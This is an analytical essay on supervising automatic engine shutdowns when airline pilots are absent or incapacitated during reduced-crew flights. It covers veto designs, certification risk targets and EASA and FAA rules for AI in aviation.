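The captain came back at 10:39:27 and tried the normal door procedure up to five times, thinking that he had mistyped the code or that his colleague was busy. A cabin crew member called the flight deck by intercom. At 10:41:52 the captain entered the emergency code, which unlocks the door after a delay unless somebody inside blocks it. Before the delay ended, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened the door by hand. The captain took control, diverted to Madrid and landed about 20 minutes later.

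The co-pilot had an undetected neurological condition, which the investigators say a medical examination would not have found without symptoms. They cite an estimate for 10,000 pilots, each with a 0.05% risk of a seizure in a year, which amounts to five seizures a year. Since pilots spend roughly a twentieth of the year in the air, one seizure would occur in flight every four years.

Lufthansa had once required a second person on the flight deck during such absences, but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. The investigators disagreed, saying that a second person could have recognised the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door. However, they formally recommended only that EASA tell airlines about the incident so that the airlines could reconsider the risk.

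EASA went further and restored its two-person recommendation in a May 2026 bulletin. It also asked airlines to define times when a pilot should not leave the flight deck, such as during a transfer between air traffic controllers. With that advice in place, the Lufthansa captain might have stayed in his seat a few minutes longer.

No equipment failed on this flight. If an engine had caught fire when the seizure began, it would have burned for ten minutes before anyone fit to act reached the controls. Fire-resistant parts are only required to withstand fire for five minutes.

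### The pilot in the toilet

The easiest supervisor to arrange is the pilot who has left the flight deck. On the Lufthansa flight, a caution came on nine seconds after the seizure began, when the co-pilot switched off the computer, and a more serious warning followed when he pushed the pedal. Both appeared only on the flight deck. An alarm repeated in the toilet could have alerted the captain less than a minute after he left.

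A repeater display could show the engine readings and the next checklist step, with a button to hold that step. Nobody appears to have published a test of one for this purpose. It would probably work best for a fire warning on a single engine, where the pilot only has to check that the aircraft is about to shut down the engine with the warning. Vibration would be much harder to judge, as it was for the pilots at Kegworth even with a full set of instruments.

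The button also creates a security problem if the toilet is in the passenger cabin, because a control that can interrupt an engine fire drill would then be outside the locked flight deck door. A designer could limit the harm by letting each press pause the drill for only a few seconds, or by making the button only acknowledge the alarm.

Even a healthy pilot may be slow to come back. In the survey by van Drongelen and colleagues, one pilot complained of sometimes waiting more than ten minutes for a toilet shared with passengers. Another, who had stomach trouble, once stayed away so long that the first officer had to fly a holding pattern during the descent. Both could still have pressed a button, so an alarm that the pilot can answer from the toilet is worth having even if the pilot returns later than planned.

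### The pilot in the bunk

Existing crew rest areas have a horn that sounds automatically for a fire or a rapid loss of cabin pressure, and a handset for talking to the flight deck. According to Rutten, Roelen and colleagues (2024), in *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, part of the EASA study, the horn would need a new trigger to sound if the lone pilot collapsed while the aircraft was working normally. They suggest a distinctive sound or a voice message to explain the emergency, but warn that someone who has just woken may not take it in.

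That rules out asking the resting pilot to approve or veto a shutdown from the bunk. It is still worth calling the pilot immediately, because they will eventually have to fly the aircraft.

On reaching the flight deck, the woken pilot must find out whether the aircraft is safe, keep the incapacitated colleague off the controls and perhaps start first aid. Cabin crew who come to help may not realise that the pilot giving the orders was asleep minutes earlier. Rutten and colleagues warn of a "leadership vacuum" in which nobody is sure who should do what, and suggest that the crew discuss this before the flight.

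A panic attack would be harder to deal with than a seizure. If the engine failure set off the attack, the lone pilot might be sitting upright, eyes open, with a hand near the switches, but doing nothing. The returning colleague might take some time to realize that nobody was handling the failure. An automatic system would also have difficulty recognizing this, and would have to determine whether to act while a pilot appeared to be in charge.

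### Cabin crew

One manufacturer has suggested that cabin crew check regularly for a pilot who has collapsed or become drowsy. Zon and Roelen considered checks every 15 minutes. If a collapse is equally likely at any moment between checks, the crew would take seven and a half minutes on average to discover it. Colleagues in the 1971 simulator study took an average of 90 seconds. Cabin crew would have to check every three minutes to match that.

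They would also be looking for a different problem, an incapacitated pilot. A visitor would almost certainly notice an unconscious pilot, but may well miss one who is confused and can still say "all fine". Zon and Roelen considered giving the visitor a list of questions to ask, but doubted that it would work well if the pilot heard the same questions every time. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew to ask them.

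Keeping a cabin crew member on the flight deck removes the wait. Under EASA's bulletin, this person should have training in oxygen masks, communication and "obvious pilot incapacitation", and at least 12 months' experience as cabin crew with the airline. The bulletin doesn't include any training on engines, so it would be unfair to expect them to judge whether the aircraft was about to shut down the correct one.

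Cabin crew may still know things about the engines that the pilots do not, as they did at Kegworth. Someone at a window could report which engine was showing flames, giving the automation or a ground operator evidence independent of the engine's own sensors. The crew would need practice in telling left from right while facing backwards, and a simple way to send the report.

### Sensors that watch the pilot

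A switch under the seat cushion would be enough to detect an empty seat. It is harder to detect that a seated pilot cannot act, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation.

Each device has weaknesses. Chest electrodes measure heart activity accurately, but they are uncomfortable, and muscle movement from talking can disturb the signal. Wrist sensors are easier to wear but less accurate. Cameras can follow the eyes for signs of drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light interfere. Electrodes on the head can distinguish sleep from concentration, though the larger sets take a long time to fit and pick up electrical interference.

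Designers also have to choose between false alarms and late ones. A very sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, but with stricter settings, Rutten and colleagues write, the algorithm needs several minutes to detect reliably that a pilot is asleep or dead.

Pilots are rarely incapacitated, so even an accurate monitor could give mostly false alarms. In a US study of airline flights from 1993 to 1998, medical problems incapacitated pilots about 0.45 times per million flight hours. Over a million hours, a monitor that caught every such case but gave one false alarm per 10,000 hours would produce 100 false alarms and, on average, less than one true alarm. That may be acceptable if the alarm only wakes a colleague, but such an alarm would be a poor reason to lock a pilot out of the controls.

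A larger share of the monitor's alarms would be true if falling asleep counted as incapacitation. Pilots in the EASA study's survey reported taking over from a totally incapacitated colleague about once in 10,000 flight hours, more than 200 times the US rate. At that rate, half of the alarms would be true. The survey figure is unreliable because it averages what pilots remembered and is raised by a few extreme answers, including one that worked out to 13 takeovers per year of flying. But fatigue was the type of incapacitation or impairment that pilots mentioned most, and the US figure covers only medical problems. A monitor might be useful mainly for detecting pilots who fall asleep.

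Some aircraft already monitor pilots' actions rather than their bodies. Boeing's crew alertness monitor displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE" if nobody touches certain controls or a microphone switch for a set time. Airbus's partners tried a similar device with 28 pilots and found that control inputs alone were not enough to judge fatigue.

The Lufthansa incident shows another flaw in this approach. The co-pilot operated several controls during the first minute of his seizure and opened the door ten minutes later. A monitor that only counted inputs would have recorded unusually high pilot activity.

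Train drivers have long had to press a switch or pedal at intervals to show that they are awake. But drivers can learn to respond without thinking, and a pedal can stay pressed when the driver is incapacitated, as happened in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia. A question that needs a sensible answer is a better test. Airline pilots use a version of this called the two-communication rule, under which they should suspect incapacitation if a colleague twice fails to respond appropriately. During an engine fire, the aircraft could ask the pilot to confirm which engine was burning, which a healthy pilot would want to do anyway.

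A human colleague uses many more signs. Of the 6,300 pilots surveyed, 3,369 had noticed a colleague's closed eyes, 1,943 had noticed inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 had noticed irrational behaviour. A camera might detect closed eyes, but recognising the other signs requires some idea of what the pilot ought to be doing.

European privacy rules restrict the use of an individual's medical data, which may prevent airlines from using the most accurate devices. *Aeromedical concerns about extended minimum crew operations* (Simons, Maher and colleagues, 2025) agrees broadly with the EASA report on the technology, describing sensors and algorithms for detecting incapacitation as "not available or insufficiently reliable". Simons worked on both, so this is hardly independent confirmation, but no manufacturer has published results that contradict it.

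### A ground operator

Of all the candidates, a person on the ground comes closest to replacing the second pilot's judgement. That person could be awake, rested and sitting in front of a large screen of engine data when the fire bell rang.

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck describe two arrangements for single-pilot flights. A ground operator could support one aircraft from take-off to landing, but they consider this unrealistic because it employs as many people as today and makes it harder for the pilot and operator to communicate. Alternatively, one operator could watch several flights and give full attention to any that needs help. The saving then depends on how many flights each operator watches.

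Toilet breaks alone would limit that number. A lone pilot who takes a five-minute break every two hours is away for 1/24 of the time. If breaks happen independently, the chance that at least two of an operator's N pilots are away at the same moment is:

1 − (23/24)^N − (N/24)(23/24)^(N−1)

With five flights, breaks would overlap about 1.6% of the time, and with 20, about 20% of the time. Airlines could avoid most overlaps by making pilots book their breaks with the operator, as long as the pilots can wait. Booking would not prevent two pilots from collapsing at once, but that would be extremely rare.

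The weak assumption here is that flights run into trouble independently of one another. A storm that closes an airport affects every flight heading there, and a failed data link can cut off all of an operator's aircraft at once. A safe staffing ratio would have to allow for days when many flights need help together, as well as for average days.

The job may also suit people badly. The operator would watch uneventful flights for hours and then have perhaps a minute to judge an engine fire on one of them. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that nobody sufficiently understands how boredom followed by a sudden rise in workload would affect the operator. At shift changes, the new operator would need to watch alongside the old one for five or ten minutes before taking over.

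In the 2010s, NASA ran simulator trials in which a pilot at a ground station took the place of the second pilot. Crews could work through difficult failures and diversions this way, but they preferred to sit together. The trials offer some support for using a remote colleague. They are weaker evidence for supervising an empty flight deck from the ground, because a pilot on board could still move the switches and describe what was happening.

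### When the link fails or somebody else uses it

A ground operator can supervise the machine only through a working data link, and the emergency may itself break that link, for instance if a burst engine damages wiring. The aircraft therefore needs a rule for what to do when it receives nothing from the ground. If it waits, a burning engine keeps burning while the link is down, and if it acts, the automation has to be good enough to shut down an engine unsupervised. So a ground operator can catch some of the machine's mistakes, but the machine must still be safe without one.

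A delayed link can confuse the operator more than a lost one. The operator might object to a step that the aircraft took ten seconds earlier, or approve a shutdown based on readings that have since changed. Each message would need a time stamp and an expiry time, and the aircraft should ignore an approval that arrives after it expires.

If an authorised operator can stop an engine from the ground, an intruder who gets into the system may be able to do the same, possibly on many aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck treat the security of the link as an unsolved problem for single-pilot flights. They point to recent jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation, in which someone blocks the signals or broadcasts false ones. False position data could mislead the automation about high ground or the nearest airport, though it would not set off an engine fire detector.

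One way to reduce this risk is to let the ground operator pause a shutdown once, for 30 seconds, but not order one. An intruder could then delay the response to a fire but could not stop a healthy engine. However, an honest operator who saw a fault the automation had missed could only call the resting pilot and explain it.

### How the candidates compare

The table combines the evidence above with the estimates of how long pilots take to wake and return. The last column is mostly inference, since no manufacturer has described such a system.

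| Supervisor | What they could notice | How soon | Could they stop or reverse a shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in the toilet | An alarm repeated there | Seconds | Yes, with a hold button, or from the seat about one to three minutes later |
| Resting pilot | A horn or voice message | About a minute after the call | Only from the seat, and not reliably until fully awake |
| Cabin crew visiting every 15 minutes | An obvious collapse | Seven and a half minutes on average | No |
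| Cabin crew member staying on the flight deck | An obvious collapse or a warning | Seconds | No, with the training EASA recommends |
| Sensors | Some kinds of incapacitation | Seconds to several minutes | No, but they can trigger a call for help |
| Air traffic controller | Unanswered radio calls | Minutes, if at all | No |
| Ground operator | Engine data and unanswered calls | Seconds, if watching and connected | Yes, if the link works and the design allows it |

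Of these people, only the pilot in the toilet and the ground operator could veto a shutdown before it happened. If the lone pilot has collapsed, only the ground operator could do so, and neither manufacturer's plan for toilet breaks appears to include a ground operator.

### Wait for consent, or act first?

Rutten and colleagues write that a quick human response to a fire is impossible while the lone pilot is incapacitated, so an eMCO aircraft must be able to handle an engine fire autonomously, including isolating the engine and extinguishing the fire. This is the strongest support for delegated authority in the EASA study.

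Their reasoning is sound, but it shows only what an eMCO aircraft would need, not that anyone can build it. They also mention that a wrong action may be irreversible, which is as much a reason to distrust a machine that acts too quickly as a pilot who does.

One possible compromise is a veto, in which the aircraft would announce the shutdown, wait for an objection and go ahead if none came. The wait helps only if it gives the supervisor time to hear the alarm, understand the situation and respond. A fire leaves only a minute or two, so the wait could hardly be longer than about 30 seconds. That might be enough for a pilot who is in the toilet and has a display, but it is too short for a pilot in a bunk.

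A veto can also stop correct actions. Suppose, for illustration, that the machine gets ten out of 10,000 engine fires wrong. A supervisor responds in time in half of all cases and recognises half of the mistakes, so the veto prevents two or three of them. If the supervisor also wrongly stops 1% of the correct shutdowns they respond to in time, about 50 burning engines keep running for longer. Stopping a correct shutdown usually does less harm than letting a mistake through, because somebody can still shut the engine down later. The veto may therefore be worth having, but only if it pauses the procedure briefly and does not cancel it.

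Silence is also hard to interpret, because an absent pilot who doesn't object within 30 seconds may agree, may not have heard the alarm, or may have collapsed. A countdown counts as supervision only if the system has confirmation that someone is listening. The pilot could provide this by pressing a button on reaching the toilet and again when the alarm sounds. Without the second press, waiting longer would serve no purpose.

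If the aircraft acts first, the supervisor can only try to correct a mistake afterwards, for instance by requesting a restart. This problem is less severe if the aircraft immediately reduces the affected engine to idle and requests an answer from the supervisor before cutting off the fuel. In a fire, however, the designer still has to choose how long the aircraft waits before cutting off the fuel without an answer.

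### What to record and whom to tell

The Spanish investigators could reconstruct the seizure because the flight data recorder had logged the changed settings and the voice recorder had picked up the sounds. They also found that the co-pilot had accidentally changed the radar mode and that it stayed that way until the end of the flight. The captain may not have noticed, or may have had more urgent things to do. A returning pilot needs a list of everything that changed, including any switches an incapacitated colleague knocked.

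For an automatic shutdown, the list should show the time of each step and whether a person or the automation moved the control, which a switch position alone does not show. Investigators would also need the readings that triggered the shutdown, the condition of the other engine at the time, the software version, every alarm sent to a person and any reply. On the A321, the voice recorder kept only the last two hours, so it would have lost an event early in a long flight.

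The returning pilot needs much less than this. A line such as "right engine shut down for fire, fuel off at 02:14, warning still on" would be enough to begin with. The system should report the warning separately from its own actions, because a completed checklist does not mean the fire is out.

A spoken announcement could tell the pilot in the toilet and the one in the bunk what the aircraft is about to do. Cabin crew need to know to come to the flight deck, and how to get in if nobody answers the door. Air traffic controllers need the call sign and notice of the engine failure and planned descent. An automatic message that no pilot on the A321 was responding would have corrected the Spanish controller's mistake within minutes.

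That message should report only what the system has measured. In the Colorado landing, "no pilot response" would have been more accurate than Autoland's report of an incapacitated pilot, and would have given controllers a reason to keep calling.

### Who answers for it?

Passengers would usually not need to prove which person or program made the mistake. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for passengers killed or injured in an accident, up to a set sum per person, even if the airline was not at fault. The airline could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. People harmed by a defective shutdown system could also claim against its maker under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

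Blaming an individual would be much harder. The commander keeps final authority over the aircraft, but it would be unjust to blame a sleeping commander for a fuel valve that software closed. It is fairer for commanders to answer for what they can control, such as leaving the seat in bad weather or when an alarm is broken. The manufacturer should answer for how the system chooses which engine to shut down, and the airline for maintaining the system and for deciding to leave one pilot on duty.

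A ground operator with a veto would also need a defined legal position. An operator who stopped a correct shutdown, or missed an incorrect one while helping another flight, could face an investigation in a foreign country. Few qualified people would accept that risk without a licence, limits on their workload and clear rules about when they must intervene. No regulator is known to have written those rules for airliners.

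The records could cause conflict. The Spanish report warns that using its contents for any purpose other than preventing accidents may lead to wrong conclusions, but a court would want the same data to decide who should pay. Pilots already object to sensors that collect medical information, and they would have more reason to if a lawyer could later ask for the recording. An airline would have to settle who may see the data, and for what purpose, before it asked a pilot to fly alone in front of a camera.

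## What would a certification authority need to be shown?

A manufacturer would have to show how often an automatic engine shutdown would go wrong and what would then happen to the aircraft. For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual limit is one per billion flight hours. In a rough calculation, a machine that mishandled 2.7% of engine failures would exceed that limit about nine times over, even if it were in sole control for only ten minutes of a ten-hour flight. Engine failures are too rare for test flights to show whether a machine meets the limit. If the machine had learned its behaviour from data, EASA's proposed rules for AI would not cover it.

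### The billion-hour target

The limit comes from guidance on paragraph 25.1309 of the design standards for large aeroplanes, which EASA and the FAA keep closely aligned. The manufacturer lists the ways the aircraft's systems could fail, judges how severe each result would be, and shows that the most severe results are the rarest. The more severe the result, the more rigorously engineers must develop the software involved, from level D up to level A.

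| Severity | Typical result | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | A clearly smaller safety margin, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

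Regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design could have no more than one accident per ten million hours caused by all its systems combined. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each one occurrence per billion hours. The 100 was a convenient guess, but the resulting figure has become standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes measurable risk limits for AI in general, uses the aviation figure for flight control as its model.

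The manufacturer must show that a catastrophic failure is rare enough to meet the numerical limit and that no single fault could cause it, however unlikely that fault is.

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick by counting past failures, but they do not give conventional software a failure rate, because a programming error is either in the code or not. The software standard DO-178C sets increasingly strict levels of checking. At level A, the strictest, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and trace that code back to the requirement. Their tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome.

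According to *Bounding the Black Box*, investigators have never attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. That record doesn't count crashes in which the software correctly followed a flawed specification. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight control software behaved as Boeing had specified, but the specification allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. The double engine shutdowns on the 787 and A220 had a similar cause, so an automatic fire shutdown would need a careful review of its specification as well as its code.

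### What happens to the pilot's share of the work?

A safety assessment normally relies heavily on the crew. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response would not overload them, the guidance lets the manufacturer assume that they will always respond correctly. The regulators consider it impractical to calculate the probability that a pilot will make a mistake. An assessment of engine fires can therefore assume that the pilots will always cut off fuel to the burning engine once the fire bell rings, although pilots sometimes shut down the wrong engine, as the crews at Kegworth and Taipei did.

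This assumption was too optimistic for the 737 MAX. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise the unwanted nose-down movement and counter it within seconds, so it rated the failure as less severe. The crews who faced the failure also had several other alarms to deal with. The FAA now acknowledges that traditional ways of assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilots' behaviour and performance.

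With nobody at the controls, the probability of a correct pilot response falls from one to zero. This affects every failure condition that relies on a pilot, not only engine fires. The manufacturer would have to identify all of these conditions and show that the aircraft could either deal with each one or wait.

It would be easy to show that the aircraft can handle some failures. Another design rule, 25.903, already requires that if one engine fails, the aircraft can keep flying safely without immediate action by the crew. This should cover the first moments after a flameout, but it doesn't ensure that the aircraft can fly for another ten minutes while fuel is still feeding a fire.

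Pilots' medical standards contain a similar allowance for a colleague. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck mention the "1% rule", which limits a pilot's risk of incapacitation to 1% a year, or roughly one in a million per hour. The usual reasoning is that a sudden collapse is critical for about a tenth of the flight, close to the ground, and that the other pilot fails to take over in one such case out of 100. The product is:

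1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour

Without a second pilot, the last factor disappears and the risk becomes one in ten million. This is mainly a problem for SiPO, because eMCO keeps two pilots on the flight deck for take-off and landing. But the calculation leaves out the cruise only because it assumes a colleague has time to take over, and that assumption is no longer safe if the colleague is asleep in a bunk when an engine is on fire.

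### Three errors with different consequences

An automatic system could leave a dangerous engine running, stop the good engine instead of the bad one, or stop an engine when nothing is wrong. No regulator has classified these failures, so the severities in the table are judgements for a twin-engine jet in cruise with both pilot seats empty.

| Error | When it can happen | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
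| Leaves a dangerous engine running | Only after a real failure | From minor, if the engine has already stopped, to catastrophic in a fire |
| Stops the wrong engine | Only after a real failure | Often catastrophic, because the other engine is damaged or burning |
| Stops a healthy engine unprompted | In any hour when the system is switched on | Hazardous if one engine stops, catastrophic if both do |

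Designers have to trade these errors against each other. A system that acts on a signal from one fire detector will miss fewer fires than one that requires signals from two, but it will also shut down more healthy engines. A single success rate could hide a bad trade-off, so the regulator would need a separate figure for each error.

### A worked example

The following calculation is illustrative. It covers the two errors that can follow a real failure, and it assumes that every such error destroys the aircraft:

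risk per flight hour = 2 × λ × f × p

Here λ is the rate per engine hour of failures that require a shutdown, the factor of 2 accounts for the two engines, f is the fraction of the flight with nobody at the controls, and p is the chance that the machine makes either error when an engine fails.

The example uses one failure per 100,000 engine hours for λ. US rules set this as the maximum average rate of in-flight shutdowns for twin-engine aircraft that fly more than three hours from an airport. Actual rates can be lower, and the figure also includes engines that stopped by themselves and healthy ones that crews shut down because of a false reading, so it probably overstates how often somebody has to stop an engine.

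Two five-minute toilet visits in a ten-hour flight make f equal to 1/60. The error rate p is 2.7%, the share of runs in the light-aircraft benchmark in which the highest-scoring AI model broke a safety constraint. Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for an airliner, so 2.7% is a placeholder.

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1/60 × 0.027 = 9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

That is nine catastrophes per billion flight hours, and the limit is one. To meet it, the machine could err in no more than 0.3% of failures.

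The result depends heavily on the assumption that every error is fatal, but United flight 328 survived a long fire, and a flameout is less urgent still. If only one error in nine destroyed the aircraft, the machine in the example would just meet the limit. A manufacturer could make that argument, but it would need evidence for each kind of failure, because shutting down the wrong engine may be less survivable than shutting down the right one late.

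Medical emergencies hardly change the result. They occur at a US rate of 0.45 per million flight hours, and even if each one left the aircraft unattended for 45 minutes, toilet visits would account for tens of thousands of times as much unattended time. Incapacitation still needs its own assessment, because the automation would have to operate without a pilot for much longer and because a burst engine could also incapacitate the pilot.

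### Adding the shutdowns that nobody asked for

The formula leaves out unprompted shutdowns because they can happen without an engine failing first. Their number depends on how many hours the system is switched on. A test made up entirely of emergencies, such as the light-aircraft benchmark, cannot measure how often they happen.

Suppose a system stops a healthy engine once per million hours of operation, and in one of every 100 such cases it stops both engines because the same software controls each side. If it is on throughout the flight, it causes a double shutdown once per 100 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is slightly more than the whole risk in the first calculation. If it is on only while the pilots' seats are empty, the rate falls by a factor of 60 to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

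Switching the system on only when it is needed is therefore very effective protection, as long as the switching is reliable. The system loses this benefit if it stays on after the pilot returns, and if it fails to switch on, the aircraft is left unprotected, possibly without anyone noticing.

Both engines can also be lost if the machine shuts one down unprompted and the other then fails independently. At the failure rate in the example, the chance that the second engine fails during a three-hour diversion is about three in 100,000. With one unprompted shutdown in a million hours, the combined risk is negligible. Nearly all of the risk of losing both engines comes from shared causes, so a manufacturer would gain more by removing those than by making single shutdowns slightly rarer.

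### What the average hides

The result of nine in a billion spreads ten minutes of risk over ten hours. During the absence itself, the calculation gives:

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.027 = 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 540 times the limit. For the aircraft to meet that average limit during those ten minutes, the machine could make no more than one error in 20,000 failures.

Halving the length of each pilot absence also halves the calculated average risk, but it doesn't make the machine any better at choosing which engine to shut down. Rarer failures lower the average too. If engine fires occurred only once in ten million engine hours, which is another assumed figure, even a machine that mishandled 30% of them would meet the billion-hour limit.

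Manufacturers can reasonably defend using averages, since regulators use them for other equipment too. Landing gear, for example, matters for only a few minutes of a flight, and passengers are exposed to the risk of the whole trip.

But 25.1309 already limits the risk on particular flights when a safeguard is missing. If an unnoticed fault leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe, recent versions of the rule require that failure to have a probability of no more than about one in 100,000 per hour. The unnoticed fault may be present for no more than about one thousandth of the time.

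This limit does not apply to an empty flight deck, which is not a hidden fault. If it did, the machine in the example would pass the first half of the test, because 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ is well below one in 100,000. It would fail the second half, because pilots would be missing for a sixtieth of the time, about 17 times as much as the rule allows for a hidden fault. A regulator could sensibly set one limit for the average flight and another for the minutes when the seats are empty.

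### Why learned systems do not fit the software standard

All of this applies whether the shutdown system is a fixed program or an AI model. A fixed program can then follow the usual DO-178C route, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why a neural network cannot. The network's behaviour comes from training data and the numerical weights that training produces. No requirement specifies those weights line by line, so engineers have no requirements to trace them to.

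EASA proposed a substitute called learning assurance in the second issue of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. The applicant shows that the training data are correct and representative, that the model can handle cases that were not in the training data, and that it stays reliable when conditions vary. The applicant must also define the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For engine shutdown, these would include the aircraft's height, the state of both engines and the kinds of sensor fault the system can handle.

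This kind of evidence produces an error rate, such as 0.3%, whereas DO-178C produces a record that engineers followed a rigorous process. The rate could be used in the worked example, but it would be valid only for failures like those in the test and wouldn't cover an engine that fails in a new way.

### EASA's levels, and where a shutdown falls

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have and what people must still do. The last column is an inference from applying EASA's definitions to engine shutdown.

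| Level | Who decides and acts? | The person's duty | An engine shutdown at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person, with help from the system | To make the decision and carry it out | A display recommends stopping the right engine, and the pilot does it |
| 2 | The system may do both | To oversee it fully and be able to override it at any time | A seated pilot watches a countdown and can stop it |
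| 3A | The system | To safeguard it from a distance | The system alerts a pilot in the toilet or a ground operator, who can hold the shutdown |
| 3B | The system | None during the operation | The lone pilot has collapsed and the colleague is asleep |

The same software would move from level 2 to level 3 when the pilot left the seat. It could then drop from 3A to 3B without warning if the pilot fainted or the link to the ground failed, so a manufacturer would have to design for 3B from the start.

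EASA also will not at first accept systems with learned parts at levels A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at level D. A system that could shut down the wrong engine over the ocean would almost certainly need level A, so these limits would rule it out even with a pilot watching.

EASA's formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, followed in November 2025. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the proposal covers only levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Ryan reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will connect the general framework to the rules for aircraft design, operations and other areas, but neither proposal is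 in force.

EASA has begun to consider level 3. In June 2026, it released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, covering operations in which the human user may be "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). The paper is draft guidance and does not authorise any operations.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, describes two kinds of oversight for level 3: remote oversight, in which a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent system takes over the monitoring from a person. Delegated oversight would suit a pilot who cannot answer, but a regulator would have to ask how independent the overseer was, because two AI models can make the same mistake, as several did in the benchmark.

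The draft would also let an applicant claim credit for a system that makes flying safer overall. According to mefby, this "net safety benefit" could lower the required assurance by one level, except for the most catastrophic failures. Manufacturers have a good case for wanting such a credit, because assessments traditionally count only the harm a system does when it fails. The credit would help an applicant certify an automatic shutdown that acts when both pilots in a two-pilot crew have collapsed. It seems unlikely to help with eMCO, because it excludes the most catastrophic failures and because the system would replace a pilot whom the airline had removed.

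EASA most recently stated its position in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. EASA (2026) insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask applicants whether the human's role is realistic in abnormal conditions, and who remains responsible when automation is advanced. An applicant who named the pilot in the toilet as the overseer would therefore have to show that this pilot could respond in time.

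Practical experience is still at a much earlier stage. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected the first approvals to go to systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other traffic. An overrun warning leaves the braking to the pilot. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the industry standard for certifying learned systems was still a draft on 2 October 2026, with publication planned for the end of the year.

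In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flying school FTE Jerez says that EASA expects no approvals at levels 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects approvals at 3B in 2050. These dates have no legal force. AI may well progress faster than that, but a better model would not by itself produce the missing rules or evidence.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the direction of AI regulation as well as its speed. It told Halldale that regulators should avoid rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. This is hard to defend as a permanent principle, since engine controllers already shut down engines without a pilot's approval. The association's other demand, that AI should meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, is much easier to defend, and EASA has accepted it in principle.

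### The American route

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's AI levels or its general rule proposal. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It favours starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience and working within existing aviation rules. Where those rules do not cover a design, the FAA can write special conditions for it.

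The FAA's 2025 automation framework sorts tasks by how much the pilot must supervise, and it applies to both AI and conventional programs. The FAA says applicants should be free to pursue the automation they choose, with more rigorous proof for higher risks. It also wants one organisation to take responsibility for the entire system, including any ground station. A manufacturer would therefore have to include a ground operator's data link in its safety case, even if another company ran the link.

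An unsupervised engine shutdown would fall into or very near the framework's autonomous category. The FAA's approach is more open than EASA's because it does not rule out a learned system in advance. However, an applicant would have to propose a way to prove that the system responds properly in every possible operating condition, which nobody has yet done.

Either regulator could consider a fixed program sooner than an AI system. EASA uses existing guidance for the conventional parts of a system, and a short program that closes a valve under stated conditions is not AI under its definition. The program would still have to meet 25.1309 and the limit on single faults, and the airline would have to follow the crewing rules.

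### Collecting evidence in stages

Manufacturers could begin with silent running, in which the system receives live data on ordinary two-pilot flights and records what it would do, but has no connection to the fuel valves. According to mefby, EASA's draft allows for something similar, called "shadow operations".

This would test unprompted shutdowns well, because the system could wrongly command one during any hour without an engine problem. A fleet of 500 twin-engine jets, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would log two million hours annually. By a standard statistical rule, three million hours without a false command, which the fleet would reach in 18 months, would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below one per million hours.

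Testing the response to real failures would take far longer. At the rate in the worked example, the same fleet would have about 40 failures a year. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.3%, the system would have to handle about 1,000 failures without a mistake, which would take 25 years. One mistake would raise the required number to nearly 1,600.

Investigators would also have to decide what the correct action was. The crew's action is a poor standard because crews make mistakes. Mechanics can usually establish afterwards which engine was damaged, so their findings would be a better standard.

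Simulators can produce 1,000 failures in days. They can also combine faults that no airline would create on purpose, such as a fire in one engine and a false oil pressure reading on the other. But a simulated engine fails only in ways its programmers thought of, and Rolls-Royce's own modelling had not predicted how the Qantas A380's engine would behave. A thousand runs of ten scenarios can also give false confidence, because an AI model that mishandles a scenario once will tend to mishandle it again, so the runs mostly test only ten situations.

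Simulator trials with pilots address the separate question of whether a person returning to the flight deck can understand what the machine has done. These trials are slow and expensive, and crews can be hard to recruit, as DLR's sleep trial showed.

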